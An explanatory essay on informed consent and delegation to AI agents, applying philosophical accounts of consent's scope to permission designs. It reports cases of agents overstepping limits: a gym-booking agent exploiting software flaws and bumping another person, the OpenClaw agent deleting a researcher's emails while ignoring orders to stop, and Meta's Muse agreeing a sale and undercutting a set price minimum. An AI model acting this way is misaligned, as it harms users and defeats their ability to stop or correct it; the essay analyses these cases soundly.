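# Informed Consent and Delegation to Agents That Act Without Step-by-Step Approval

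## What does it mean to let an agent act without asking each time?

Delegation means giving someone authority to decide and act on one's behalf within some range. The person who gives the authority is the principal, and whoever acts on it is the agent. A client who instructs a lawyer and a patient who agrees to an operation are both principals. They agree to something fairly general, and the lawyer or surgeon then takes many steps without asking them about each one.

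Software can now fill the agent's role. An AI assistant answers a question or drafts a text and leaves the user to act on it. An AI agent takes a series of actions with other tools and software to reach a goal the user has set (The Indian Express, 2026). The user is usually the principal. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), stresses that delegation is more than dividing a job into smaller jobs, because authority and responsibility pass to the agent along with the work. A calculator also does work for its user, but the user doesn't give it any decisions to make.

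In what economists call the principal-agent problem, an agent acting for someone else, the principal, may have its own motives, hide information and serve itself. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models did conceal their aims. A badly specified objective can also lead an agent astray without any concealment. Even a perfectly loyal agent raises the question of permission, because it still has to decide things the principal never thought about.

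### A trip rebooked in forty actions

Suppose a woman's plans change and she asks an AI agent to rebook her work trip for under €600. The agent has access to her mail, calendar and payment card, and it finishes the job in 40 actions. Most are searches and page loads that nobody would want to hear about. But it also reads her mail to find the old booking, moves a meeting that clashes with the new flight, cancels her existing non-refundable ticket, and writes to a client that she will be late. She approved the task but none of the 40 actions individually.

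She would probably approve some of them. The cancelled ticket is harder to judge, because the airline keeps the money and it is unclear from her instruction whether the lost fare counts towards the €600. The message to the client raises a different problem, because it goes out in her name to someone who had no say in the arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues group sending an external email with executing a financial trade or deleting a database. They treat all three as irreversible, so the agent's authority should be tighter than for a reversible step such as drafting an email. By that test, the agent could draft the note to the client freely, but its authority to send it should be more limited.

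An agent's access to a user's accounts doesn't show what the user authorised it to do. An agent that can log in to her email is technically able to send anything from it, but she plainly did not authorise that. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with AI agents and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. An action the user did not authorise is overreach, even if it does no harm. The Indian Express reported a case in Australia in which a man asked his agent to help him move up the waitlist for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person who was ahead of him on the list.

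Each of the gym agent's steps looks bad on its own, but in other cases every step looks fine and the trouble comes from the sequence. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) separates three levels: users authorise a task, the software's permissions apply to single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A user can therefore read a log full of approved operations and learn very little about where they were leading. The traveller's 40 actions are an example. Moving a meeting and sending a note to a client are each minor, but together they may change a working relationship that she had been handling with some care.

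### What informed consent requires

Whether her one yes covers all this depends partly on what kind of yes it was. Philosophers have worked out the idea of informed consent mostly for medicine and medical research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats the term as shorthand for consent that is informed and voluntary and that comes from someone capable of deciding. It is convenient to split this into five elements:

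- Disclosure: whoever seeks the consent supplies the relevant facts.
- Understanding: the other person takes those facts in. Disclosure does not guarantee it. Many participants in clinical trials fail to appreciate that they might receive a placebo instead of the treatment under study.
- Voluntariness: nobody coerces the person, for example by threatening to make her seriously worse off unless she agrees.
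- Competence, which doctors call capacity: the person is able to make this decision.
- Authorisation: the person actually gives permission, by signing a form, say, or by silently holding out an arm for the needle.

The traveller is a competent adult, nobody threatened her, and she authorised something. Disclosure and understanding are harder to establish. When she typed her request, the agent had not yet found that the old ticket would have to be cancelled, so nobody could tell her.

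According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to an action under a certain description. The traveller said yes to "rebook my trip", but it is unclear whether that covers cancelling a ticket or writing to a client. The range of actions that consent permits is called its scope, and philosophers disagree about what determines it. A standing permission is a single permission given in advance for many later actions.

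She might also have waived her claim to be asked, as patients do when they tell a doctor to spare them the details and decide for them. Bioethicists usually disapprove of waivers that authorize whatever the physician considers appropriate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a waiver much easier to accept when the patient can take it back at any time. The traveller said nothing about being asked, and it isn't obvious that her silence amounts to a waiver.

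### Four ways of giving an AI agent permission

The makers of AI agents have had to turn all this into buttons and settings. Their products offer roughly four arrangements, often in combination.

The most cautious arrangement is per-step approval, in which the agent needs a yes before each action, or each action of a certain kind. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a version called Manual mode. Anthropic says it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Approving every step of the trip would mean answering 40 questions, nearly all of them about trivia. Researchers have now studied whether people read such prompts with any care.

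Alternatively, the agent can write a plan and let the user approve the whole thing. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes this process for an agent that operates a web browser. The plan lists the websites the agent will visit and the approach it will take. Once the user approves, the agent works independently within those limits. It still checks before certain sensitive steps, such as downloading a file, and it must ask before departing from the plan. (This product could not complete the traveller's task, because Anthropic bars it from making purchases in any mode.) A plan would help her if the agent knew about the non-refundable ticket when it wrote the plan. If the problem surfaced at action 23, she would be relying on the agent to notice that it had left the plan.

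A third option is for the user to set rules beforehand for what the agent may always do, what it must ask about and what it may never do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version for people without a software background. The user picks "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories described in everyday language (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information). Yan points out that only "allow" and "never" settle anything in advance, because "ask" requires the user to decide on each action in that category when it comes up.

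The designers of such rules do not all agree on which actions need one. One setting in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lets the software read from a connected account freely and ask only before making changes. Under that setting, the traveller's agent could read all her mail without asking, whereas Yan gives private information its own rule, on a par with spending. Users also differ in what they want to allow. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a company-wide policy that blocks passport details from going to any website other than a recognised airline's. It would be too strict for a customer who wants to use a specialist booking service, and too lax for one who never wants to share her passport details.

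Finally, an automated check can take the user's place. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic, it blocks anything that goes beyond the user's request, targets systems it does not recognise, or seems to come from hostile text the agent has read. Recent versions of Claude Code use this mode by default when a person uses them in a terminal, although Anthropic warns that it reduces prompts without guaranteeing safety. The traveller would see very little, and a model would decide whether "rebook my trip" covers cancelling her ticket, a question she might have wanted to answer herself.

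Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in early summer 2026. They found that the commercial products often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they couldn't see into or control much.

### An agent that did not wait

An agent can act without permission even when its principal has clearly told it to wait. In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to tidy her email. According to her posts, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting anyway. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it at 6:01 not to do that, and ordering it to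 stop at 6:02 and 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down the processes there.

According to Yue, the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger and triggered compaction, a step in which the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long for the model to handle, and her instruction was lost. When she confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it remembered her rule and had violated it. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* includes the full reply. The reply is poor evidence of the cause, because Yue had just restated the rule in the message the agent was answering. It is better evidence of the damage, which the agent put at hundreds of emails trashed or archived.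 Some retellings describe a greater loss. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a speaker at a Barcelona trade fair telling the audience that Yue had lost her entire inbox.

Yue had asked the agent only for suggestions and kept the deleting for herself, so every deletion clearly exceeded her consent. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code that the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt only shape what the model tries to do. Yue's "don't action" was a prompt instruction, so the software did not enforce it. A "never delete" rule stored outside the conversation, in software that checks each command, would have survived the compaction. The traveller's problem is different and in some ways harder, because she never said which decisions she was keeping.

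### Two ethical views

Suppose the traveller's agent gets her a good flight for €540, the client is gracious about it, and she never thinks about the old ticket again. Did it matter that nobody asked her?

Consequentialism is the view that acts or rules are right or wrong according to the value of their outcomes. For a consequentialist, asking is an act with good and bad effects like any other. A question interrupts her, and the fare may rise while the agent waits for a reply. But she knows things that the agent does not, perhaps that this client takes offence easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this line of thought in medical ethics to the utilitarian John Stuart Mill: patients are typically the best judges of their own good and care about it far more than their doctors do. Asking also protects trust, since people who discover that someone has acted behind their backs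 become less willing to cooperate in future. A consequentialist's first answer is therefore that the agent may go ahead whenever asking would be expected to do more harm than good. If the agent really does know better and she will never find out, little seems to be left of either reason for asking. Many people feel that she still had a claim to be asked, which is an obvious worry for this answer.

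Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong, for example because they violate a right, even when they produce the better outcome. The standard medical example is a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Doctors who transfuse her by force may save her life, but on this view they still wrong her. Some deontologists appeal to a right of ownership over oneself, others to Immanuel Kant's idea that a person is an end and never merely a means. Mail and money are less intimate than blood, but the philosopher Judith Thomson held that even touching an unwilling person's shoes is a small transgression. So the agent needs the traveller's permission to open her mail or spend her money, and a good result doesn't replace that permission. Consent makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong, and she can give it once for many actions, so the agent need not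 ask 40 times. A deontologist will ask what she actually permitted. "She would have said yes" appeals to hypothetical consent, which is the consent a person would have given if asked, and some bioethicists dismiss presumed consent as a fiction. Kant's view doesn't fit easily with theirs because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he tied respect for persons to what they could rationally agree to, regardless of what they had actually agreed to.

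## How can one act of consent cover many later actions?

### Waiving a claim

Deontologists usually explain how consent works in terms of claims. The traveller has a claim against other people that they not spend her money or read her mail, and they have a matching duty not to. When she consents, she waives the claim and ends their duty, so an act that would have wronged her no longer does. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who is desperate to catch a flight and asks to borrow another person's car. Once the owner agrees, taking the car doesn't violate the owner's right to it, even though the same act would have been theft without that agreement.

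In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compares consent to magic because people can change one another's rights and obligations just by deciding to, sometimes with only a nod. Consent removes a duty, and she pairs it with promising, which creates one.

Under this mechanism, one act of consent can cover many actions. An owner who lends her car for the weekend waives her claim to it for that whole time, so she doesn't have to approve each trip. The traveller can likewise waive her claim over up to €600 for a flight, and the agent may then make any payment that fits those terms. Renzo's account of why people have the power to consent helps explain why one act of consent should be able to cover so much. Someone who wants a neighbour to water her plants while she is away needs him to enter her apartment. If she couldn't consent to this, he could help her only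 by wronging her. If she could consent only to one action at a time, she would have to stay reachable for every visit, which would largely defeat the purpose of asking him.

Renzo points out that even with the owner's waiver, borrowing the car might be wrong all things considered, for example because the trip is unimportant and the owner's family badly needs the car. In *The Normative Force of Consent* (2024), Hurd distinguishes eight accounts of what consent does. On six of them, consent removes an obligation that the other person would otherwise have had. On the other two, it only prevents the person who gave it from complaining later, and the act may still be a serious wrong. If one of those two were right, the traveller might have no standing to complain about her cancelled ticket even though the agent should not have cancelled it. Most of the debate about scope assumes that consent removes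 an obligation.

### The same act under two descriptions

Because consent is to an act under a description, a man who lets a doctor touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam, to take the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, hasn't consented to the same touching for some other purpose. Descriptions are also what allow one yes to cover many acts, since a broad description fits many of them. "Rebook my trip" fits the purchase of any of a dozen flights, and the traveller doesn't need to know which one the agent will choose. (Whether such broad consent can be informed is a further question.)

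Every act fits several descriptions. When the agent cancels the old ticket, it gives up a seat she no longer needs, which seems like part of rebooking, but it also forfeits her fare, which seems like something to ask her about. When it writes to the client, it is dealing with the new arrival time, but it is also speaking on her behalf. She agreed to something under one description and never considered the other, so we can't tell what she permitted from the words she typed alone.

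### Would Kant need her actual yes?

Kant's rule against treating a person merely as a means seems to offer a way around the problem. If an act can satisfy that rule without the person's actual consent, the exact scope of the consent she gave matters less. Kant scholars disagree about whether it can. *Never Merely as a Means* (2023), an article in *Kantian Review*, traces the dispute to Kant's example of a false promise, in which a man borrows money he knows he will never repay. The lender agrees to a loan, but he can't agree to the deception, because it works only if he doesn't know about it. Scholars have drawn three tests from this example: whether the person could have consented, whether it would have been rational for her to consent, and whether she actually did.

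The possible-consent test mainly rules out deception and force. An agent that hid the cancellation from the traveller would fail it, while one that listed the cancellation on her screen with a working stop button would probably pass. The rational-consent test is also easy to pass for the ticket, since keeping a booking for a flight she won't take would do her no good. The note to the client is less clear, because whether it was sensible depends on her relationship with the client, which she understands much better than the agent does.

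Both tests seem to permit too much in cases of delegation. Suppose an agent books the traveller a sensible holiday she never asked for and tells her about it openly. It would be rational for her to agree to the holiday, but the agent has still spent her money without permission. To rule that out, a Kantian has to require actual consent and then say what it covered.

"Merely as a means" may also not be the right complaint. The borrower in Kant's example uses the lender for his own ends, whereas the traveller's agent is working for hers. A principle from the philosopher Alan Donagan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits better. It holds that nobody may legitimately interfere with a person's pursuit of happiness in whatever way seems best to her. But the encyclopedia also describes a case that is difficult for such views to explain, in which a surgeon takes advantage of a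 patient's anaesthesia to carry out an experimental procedure. The patient wasn't doing anything at the time, so the surgeon hardly stopped her from deciding what to do, yet he wronged her gravely. Similarly, an agent that cancels a ticket while its user sits in a meeting doesn't block any decision she is making. If it wrongs her, the more natural explanation is that the ticket was hers and she had not waived her claim over it.

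### What she meant and what she got across

Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, asks what determines which actions an act of consent covers. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of an owner who tells a friend that he may stay in her summer home while she is away. Her consent may or may not also allow him to bring his partner or his dog. Dougherty considers three answers to what determines the scope of consent, each linked to a view of what consent is.

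On the mental account, consent is a state of mind, and it covers an action if and only if the person giving it intends to release the other from the duty not to do that action. The friend may bring his dog if the owner means to allow it, whether or not she has told him. The argument from autonomy for this account is that people have the most control over their own boundaries when they can change them just by deciding to, without also having to communicate the decision.

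Dougherty argued that consent needs communication because promising does. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) replied that promises need communication but consent doesn't. They differ slightly about which attitude constitutes consent, but all three hold that the attitude changes the morality of another person's conduct before anyone expresses it. Elsewhere, Alexander has compared consent to abandoning property, which he thinks also takes only a state of mind. Renzo thinks neither comparison helps much, because each already assumes an answer to whether consent needs communication.

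A case from Dougherty's book makes the mental account look doubtful. Someone is willing to let other people use their car but has never told anyone so, and a joyrider breaks in and takes it. Dougherty concludes that the joyrider acts without consent. A defender of the account could answer that being willing to give permission is different from giving it, even privately. Renzo describes a case that is harder for opponents of the account. A father watches through a security camera as his estranged son reaches for money in his car. The father can't contact him but doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks that the son then doesn't steal, although he still acts disrespectfully. Renzo admits that many readers will disagree, and calls this sort of consent defective. The person acting still owes something, such as an apology or an explanation,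 because they took no notice of whether the other had consented.

On the mental account, what the agent may do depends on what the traveller intended when she typed her request. If she realised that a new flight meant giving up the old ticket and accepted the loss, the agent may cancel it. More likely, she didn't think about the old ticket. She may still have intended to let the agent do whatever rebooking takes, and a general intention like that can cover steps she never pictured. If it couldn't, the account would permit almost nothing that makes an agent useful. But people rarely decide how much such an intention covers, so there may be no fact about whether she meant to permit the note to the client. On this account, there is no permission without an intention. If she did privately mean to allow the note, but the agent sent it without any regard for what she wanted, Renzo would presumably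 say that the agent still owes her an explanation.

The successful communication account adds a second requirement. A person consents only if she successfully communicates her permission, and her consent covers an action only if the other person correctly understands her as intending to permit it. The argument is that her consent doesn't control what someone does unless he acts because of it. The scope of the traveller's permission is then the overlap between what she intended to permit and what the agent understood her to permit. If she meant it to cancel the old ticket but it read her request as a search for a second flight, it has no permission to cancel. If it assumed that writing to clients was part of the job but she didn't intend that, it has no permission to write to them.

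Renzo objects that, on this account, an accident can prevent someone from giving consent. If an email lending someone a bicycle ended up in a spam filter, the lender would have failed to give permission even though she did everything she could. Some philosophers therefore require only that she try to communicate. With an AI agent, it is also hard to say what counts as understanding her.

The mental and communication accounts agree that an action can't fall within someone's consent unless she intended to permit it. Dougherty rejects this, mostly because of cases involving mistakes. In Woodard's version, the owner of the summer home says "Please, bring your dog!" while believing that her friend has a golden retriever, but he has a Labrador. She intended to permit only the golden retriever. Surely he may still bring his dog, and this seems true even if she privately hoped to keep Labradors out,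 because the public meaning of what she said outweighs her private intention. Similarly, if the traveller tells her agent to cancel the old flight, wrongly believing that the ticket is refundable, and the agent can't know about her mistake, then by Dougherty's reasoning the cancellation falls within the scope of her consent, although she never meant to give up the fare.

Woodard isn't convinced that such cases settle the matter. Someone who thinks consent requires intention can say that the traveller did not consent to losing her fare, but that the agent was blameless because it had good reason to believe she had. On this view the agent made an excusable mistake, while on Dougherty's it did something she had permitted. Woodard suspects that intuitions about such contrived examples aren't precise enough to tell these views apart. That worry seems fair, since another reviewer counted 52 such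 examples in the book.

### The evidence a careful recipient would have

Dougherty's own position is the evidential account. Consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else acts, such as a request or a statement of permission, and evidence about how to interpret that behaviour fixes its scope. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, reproduces the full principle. It has three conditions, and an action falls within a person's consent at a given time if and only if it meets all of them:

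1. The person has given consent and has not revoked it.
2. The evidence already available to the recipient sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intended her consent to apply to this action.
3. The evidence that the recipient would have after making the inquiries he has a duty to make also sufficiently supports that interpretation.

Evidence about what the consent covers counts only if both people must reasonably accept that it is relevant. It can include conventions, their history together and what the recipient knows about the consenting person's preferences. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if the recipient got it wrong. The friend with the dog can perhaps rely on convention for a weekend visit, but if the house is full of white carpets, he should ask first.

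The argument for this view starts from Dougherty's claim that consent matters because the person who receives it can use it to justify his actions to the person who gave it. If a woman asks a man why he took her dog out, he can answer, "You asked me to walk your dog." An intention she kept to herself would not help him justify what he did, and he can hardly be expected to obey a restriction she never expressed.

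This suits the traveller's situation quite well, because an agent has only evidence to go on. Rebooking a flight normally means giving up the old one, so her request partly supports cancelling. If the old fare was €40, that is probably enough. If it was €900, a mistake would cost more than the budget for the new flight, and a message to her would take seconds to send. In that case the agent has a duty to inquire, and her consent covers the cancellation only if the answer she would have given supports it. The note to the client fails earlier, at the second condition. A request about flights is weak evidence that she wants software to write to her customers, unless she has let the agent do so on previous trips. She hasn't yet permitted the note, even if she would have agreed to it.

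Ichikawa thinks Dougherty's account confuses whether someone has consented with whether the other person has done enough to find out. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor ought to make sure the patient means to agree. The ordinary explanation is that the patient may or may not have consented, so the doctor has to check. On Dougherty's principle, however, the doctor can be confident that the patient has *not* consented, because the evidence is still insufficient. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and how familiar the patient is with medical terms, the evidence may become sufficient, and the patient would then count as having consented without doing anything more.

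An AI agent could easily end up in the same position. Suppose that at action 5 it has no evidence that the traveller wants it to write to clients. By action 31 it has read enough of her mail to learn that she regularly asks a human assistant to warn clients about delays. Dougherty's principle then has the odd result that the scope of her permission may have grown between the two actions while she sat in a meeting. The principle would also give the agent a reason to read more of her mail in search of permissions, although reading her mail itself requires permission.

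Ichikawa prefers to keep the duties separate. If a neighbour asks to use someone's back yard and a passing train drowns out the owner's yes, the neighbour has consent. He should still check before inviting his friends over. If he doesn't, he has been careless about the owner's rights but hasn't violated them. The distinction matters more in medicine, where acting outside a patient's consent is assault. Ichikawa imagines a fully licensed doctor with a foreign degree who works in a community where some people may object to foreign-trained doctors. Dougherty's principle appears to imply that she assaults every patient whose views on this she hasn't investigated, including those who don't mind.

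Woodard's objections are more practical. The principle requires a recipient to weigh conventions, personal history and the burden of asking, and then to judge what both people must reasonably accept as evidence. People who disagree about whether an action was permitted will probably disagree about those things too. She also finds it odd that, on Dougherty's view, people can't consent by accident but can have very little control over what they have consented to.

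These objections are strongest against the evidential account as a theory of whether consent exists. They are weaker against it as advice to an agent about to act, because Ichikawa agrees that someone in doubt ought to check. The two would still disagree about how to judge the action afterwards. If the agent wrote to the client without asking the traveller, who had meant all along to allow it, Dougherty would have to say that the agent acted outside her consent, while Ichikawa could say that it acted within her consent but carelessly.

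### What "Allow Always" allowed

A real case from September 2026 is harder than the traveller's in one respect, because the user had explicitly granted a standing permission. Matt Robb, a Toronto-based content creator who reviews technology, let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including a computer keyboard priced at 15 Canadian dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse made a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports, from Robb's screenshots, that the buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and waited. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

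Robb at first objected that he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. He then went through the records with Meta's staff. According to SMARTmania's Czech account, *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, they found that Muse had offered him a choice during setup between one-time and lasting permission to message buyers, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template containing a pickup address he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to check with him before accepting any particular offer. Meta said its review found no breach of its privacy controls, and according to Mint it also promised to make the permission prompt clearer.

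If Robb described his expectations accurately, the mental account implies that Muse acted outside his consent both times. He meant to let it send messages, but to make the decisions about offers and about who received his address himself. The communication account implies the same, since it also requires that he intended to permit the action. His intention is hard to establish, though, because the best evidence of it is what he said after a stranger had come to his door.

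The evidential account treats the two actions differently. A seller who types a pickup address into a template for messages to buyers, and then chooses to always allow those messages, has given fairly strong evidence that buyers may receive the address. Robb's private expectation that Muse would check first looks much like the owner's private objection to Labradors. The stakes count against this reading, because a home address is sensitive and nobody can take it back from a stranger. But on the available evidence, Meta can reasonably argue that Robb permitted Muse to share the address, at least with someone coming to collect an item.

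Meta's case for the sale is weaker. Permission to send messages does not obviously include permission to agree a price, even though an agent agrees a price by sending a message. The evidence about what users should have expected was also mixed. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* notes that Meta had advertised Marketplace-style negotiation as something Muse could do, but had also said that Muse would request permission for sensitive actions. A user who had read the second statement could reasonably expect Muse to ask before committing him to a late-evening meeting at his home, and asking would have taken little effort. So the deal probably fell outside his consent on all three accounts. Meta's finding that no privacy control was breached is weak evidence against this, since a control can work as designed while the user misunderstands it.

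For another item, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, a mistake Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press. Robb had stated that limit in advance, so this was an error regardless of what "always" meant.

Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (November 2026) tells users that "Each yes covers only what you approved." Robb and Meta could both have accepted that sentence in September and still disagreed about the keyboard deal. The announcement's rule that purchases need approval every time is more useful, but it doesn't mention sales. On the night of the failed pickup, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any collection. If he had said so during setup, the keyboard deal would have been outside his consent on the mental, communication and evidential accounts alike.

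## Can consent be informed when the person does not know what the agent will do?

The traveller's consent may cover an action she never thought about, such as cancelling a cheap ticket, but still not be informed. Informed consent seems to require that she know what she is permitting, and the agent chose its 40 actions as it went along.

The agent could have done all its research first and then shown her a complete list, but checking 40 items is much of the work she wanted to hand over. So three claims that each look reasonable seem to conflict:

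1. Consent is informed only if the person understands what she is permitting.
2. A person who delegates a task usually doesn't know which actions the agent will take.
3. A person who delegates a task can still give informed consent.

If the person is permitting an arrangement rather than a list of actions, she may fully understand what she is consenting to, even without knowing what the agent will do.

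### Authorising an agent and authorising an act

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, define informed consent as autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it if she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without other people substantially controlling her decision. By authorising an action, she knowingly uses her own authority to give another person the right to act and takes on some responsibility for what follows. A child who submits to a spanking at school doesn't authorise it, and Faden and Beauchamp think patients often submit to doctors in the same way.

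The definition doesn't require her to identify each action. Faden and Beauchamp say a person can authorise one carefully described procedure or, more broadly, let someone act within general guidelines. If a patient authorised her physician to make all her treatment decisions, they would count even that as informed consent to the arrangement.

They distinguish autonomous authorisation from effective consent, which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, a well-informed 19-year-old donates a kidney to her twin sister in a state where people can't legally consent to surgery until they are 21. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent isn't effective. Permission settings for AI agents can produce effective consent without autonomous authorisation. When Matt Robb chose "Allow Always", his consent was presumably effective under Meta's rules. But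 if he expected Muse to check each offer with him, he hadn't autonomously authorised it to accept one.

Beauchamp and Childress, in *Respect for Autonomy*, consider a patient who signs a consent form without reading it. If she is trusting her physician, her signature may autonomously authorise the physician to proceed. It doesn't autonomously authorise the procedure, because she lacks material information about it.

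The traveller is in a similar position. She can autonomously authorise the agent to rebook her trip even though she knows nothing about the cancellation and so hasn't autonomously authorised it as a separate act. The three claims no longer conflict, because she has to understand only the arrangement. But this doesn't settle whether authorising an agent is enough for everything the agent then chooses to do.

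General consent is surely enough for the searches and page loads. Beauchamp and Childress describe a medical practice where it looks inadequate. Patients who enter a teaching hospital typically agree that students may take part in their care, and some hospitals have relied on that consent to let students practise pelvic examinations on women under anaesthesia. The examinations aren't especially risky, but some women readily agree to them while others see them as a violation of their dignity, so a woman's general consent is poor evidence of whether she would agree to one. Beauchamp and Childress think hospitals should ask for specific consent or use volunteers. The note to the traveller's client is a much milder case of the same problem. Some people would be grateful for it and others would be furious, and the agent can't tell how the traveller would react just because she trusts it to book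 flights.

### Sreenivasan's dilemma

Even the understanding that Faden and Beauchamp require may be too much. In a University of Oxford talk, *Waiver or Understanding*, the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argues that valid consent doesn't depend on understanding the information that professionals have a duty to disclose. He discusses clinical trials, where researchers owe volunteers a standard disclosure but where, in many jurisdictions, a volunteer may waive some or all of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

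1. A person may waive the disclosure about a trial and still validly consent to join.
2. A person who waives the disclosure won't understand it, unless she already knows what it contains.
3. So a person can validly consent to join without understanding the disclosure.
4. So understanding the disclosure isn't a necessary condition of valid consent.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who bases informed consent on autonomy. They usually say that volunteers must understand the disclosure because of autonomy, but autonomy also seems to support the waiver. A volunteer who chooses what to hear is shaping the conditions of her own decision, and a researcher who insists on telling her everything makes her decide under conditions she rejects. Sreenivasan concludes that autonomy can't justify both the right to waive and the requirement to understand, because the two are inconsistent. Since autonomy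 clearly justifies the waiver, the requirement needs some other defence.

Sreenivasan gives three cases in which it could be reasonable to want to join a trial without hearing all the details. One person knows that too much information leads to bad decisions and wants only what matters to her, which may differ from what experts think matters. (In a survey he cites, 95% of ethics board members but only 58% of research subjects rated being told about the right to withdraw as highly important.) Another is dying, has already decided to try the last available therapy, and fears that the details would scare her off. The third is a healthy volunteer who wants to advance science and has the same fear.

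The traveller is most like the person avoiding overload, but that volunteer could still ask the researchers for the information she declined if she changed her mind. The traveller doesn't have that option, because no list exists to ask for.

An autonomy theorist can reply that the requirement and the waiver apply to different information, which Sreenivasan accepts would make them consistent. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) divides the information this way, although he appeals to people's need for protection rather than to autonomy. He thinks someone who chooses to ignore a proper disclosure can often be responsible for her own ignorance, like people who tick a box to say they have read terms and conditions of reasonable length when they haven't. But he doesn't think this applies to all information.

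In Dougherty's main example, a refugee is trapped in a damaged shelter, and a medic who doesn't speak his language offers by gestures to pull him out. Pulling him out carries a 50% risk of paralysis. Engineers could rescue him safely, but there is a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse and kill him before they do. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has explained as much as anyone could, but Dougherty thinks the consent is invalid because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. The medic must instead decide based on the refugee's best interests. Dougherty concludes that people must know that major risks and benefits exist, roughly how large they are, and what else they could choose, but not what each risk consists of. For example, a patient can accept a large chance of minor side effects even if the doctor never manages to explain what they are.

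The autonomy theorist can also say that the waiver itself must be informed, and Sreenivasan agrees with this too. A volunteer who declines to hear a trial's risks must know that there are risks and that she won't know what they are, but she needn't know the figures. Faden and Beauchamp could say the same about their patient who hands over all her treatment decisions. This keeps a requirement of understanding but gives up the claim Sreenivasan was attacking, that volunteers must understand the standard disclosure.

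In *Waiver or Understanding?*, a summary of the talk, Crisp points out that an autonomy theorist might reject Sreenivasan's conception of autonomy. He suggests asking which conception would be most useful for the purpose at hand. Since the purpose of trials is to promote health, he thinks this might favour a conception that covers a person's choices over time, which would support Sreenivasan after all.

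The argument also has a gap, because one value can support two incompatible policies. Concern for a child's welfare is a reason both to let him climb a tree and to keep him out of it. Similarly, autonomy might give some support to both the waiver and the requirement of understanding, and the theorist would then have to weigh them case by case. This is probably the autonomy theorist's best reply. The weighing would presumably favour the waiver when the stakes are low, as with most of the traveller's 40 actions, and the requirement when they are high.

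### How broad can a permission be?

Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they store blood or tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet. They could ask donors for specific consent to each study as it comes up, or for blanket consent, also called carte blanche, which permits any use. Broad consent lies between these and permits a described range of future uses.

The bioethicist Mark Sheehan has argued that broad consent can be fully informed, because the donor is choosing to let someone else select the studies and can know what matters to that choice. Critics reply that donors can't autonomously agree to studies they know nothing about. Both could be right, since the critics are talking about authorising each study and Sheehan is defending the decision to delegate. The same distinction came up with the unread consent form.

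Since 2018, US federal rules have allowed broad consent, but only for storing and reusing identifiable information and biological samples. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*45 CFR § 46.116*, 2019), researchers must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the permission to cover them. They must also explain the foreseeable risks, how long they may keep the material, whether they might share it, what kinds of institutions might use it, and that donors can stop participating without penalty. If donors won't get details of particular studies, researchers must say so, and must tell them that they might have refused some of those studies. An ethics board can't drop any of these requirements. If a donor refuses broad consent, the board can't waive consent to let researchers use the material anyway.

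The warning about studies that donors might have refused is a good model for AI agents. A comparable notice would warn the traveller that the agent will take steps without telling her, including some she might have refused. Broad consent also adds administrative work. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* says the university doesn't plan to use it, partly because investigators would need a sophisticated tracking system.

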